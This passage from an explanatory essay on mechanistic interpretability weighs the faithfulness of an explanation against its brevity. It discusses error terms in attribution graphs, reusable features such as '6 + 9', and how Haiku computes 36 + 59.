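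The sparsity penalty can also favor an unfaithful explanation because it is shorter. Olah's datapoint feature describes p with one active feature, while the faithful explanation needs three. Olah therefore separates faithfulness from brevity and puts faithfulness first. A faithful explanation that is longer than necessary takes more time to read, but readers can still learn true things from it.

A fair measure of an explanation's length should also include everything it relies on. A graph with 55 nodes reproduces the model's output only with the copied attention patterns and the error terms, so it is longer than its node count suggests. There is one error term for every layer and position, and each is a list as long as the residual stream. Leaving the error terms out is reasonable when they have little influence on the output, but for the scrambled request they contained most of what needed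 explaining.

Descriptions that cover many outputs at once can also shorten an explanation. The "6 + 9" feature appears in sums, citations and tables of astronomical measurements, so anyone who has understood it once can reuse that understanding. Ameisen and colleagues tried to extend this advantage to whole mechanisms by finding connections between features that hold for every prompt. They succeeded for addition, but elsewhere many of the strongest connections had no effect because they linked features that are never active together.

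It is unclear how far such compression can go. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize well, and they think mechanistic interpretability would be intractable otherwise. They accept that a model may also memorize answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. Lindsey and colleagues report that even for fairly simple prompts, a faithful description of Haiku's mechanisms apparently requires an overwhelmingly large graph.

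A small part of a large graph can be enough to answer a specific question. A reader needs only the features for the two last digits and the "6 + 9" feature to explain why Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 ends in 5. She also needs the path for approximate size to explain why the answer is 95 and not 85.
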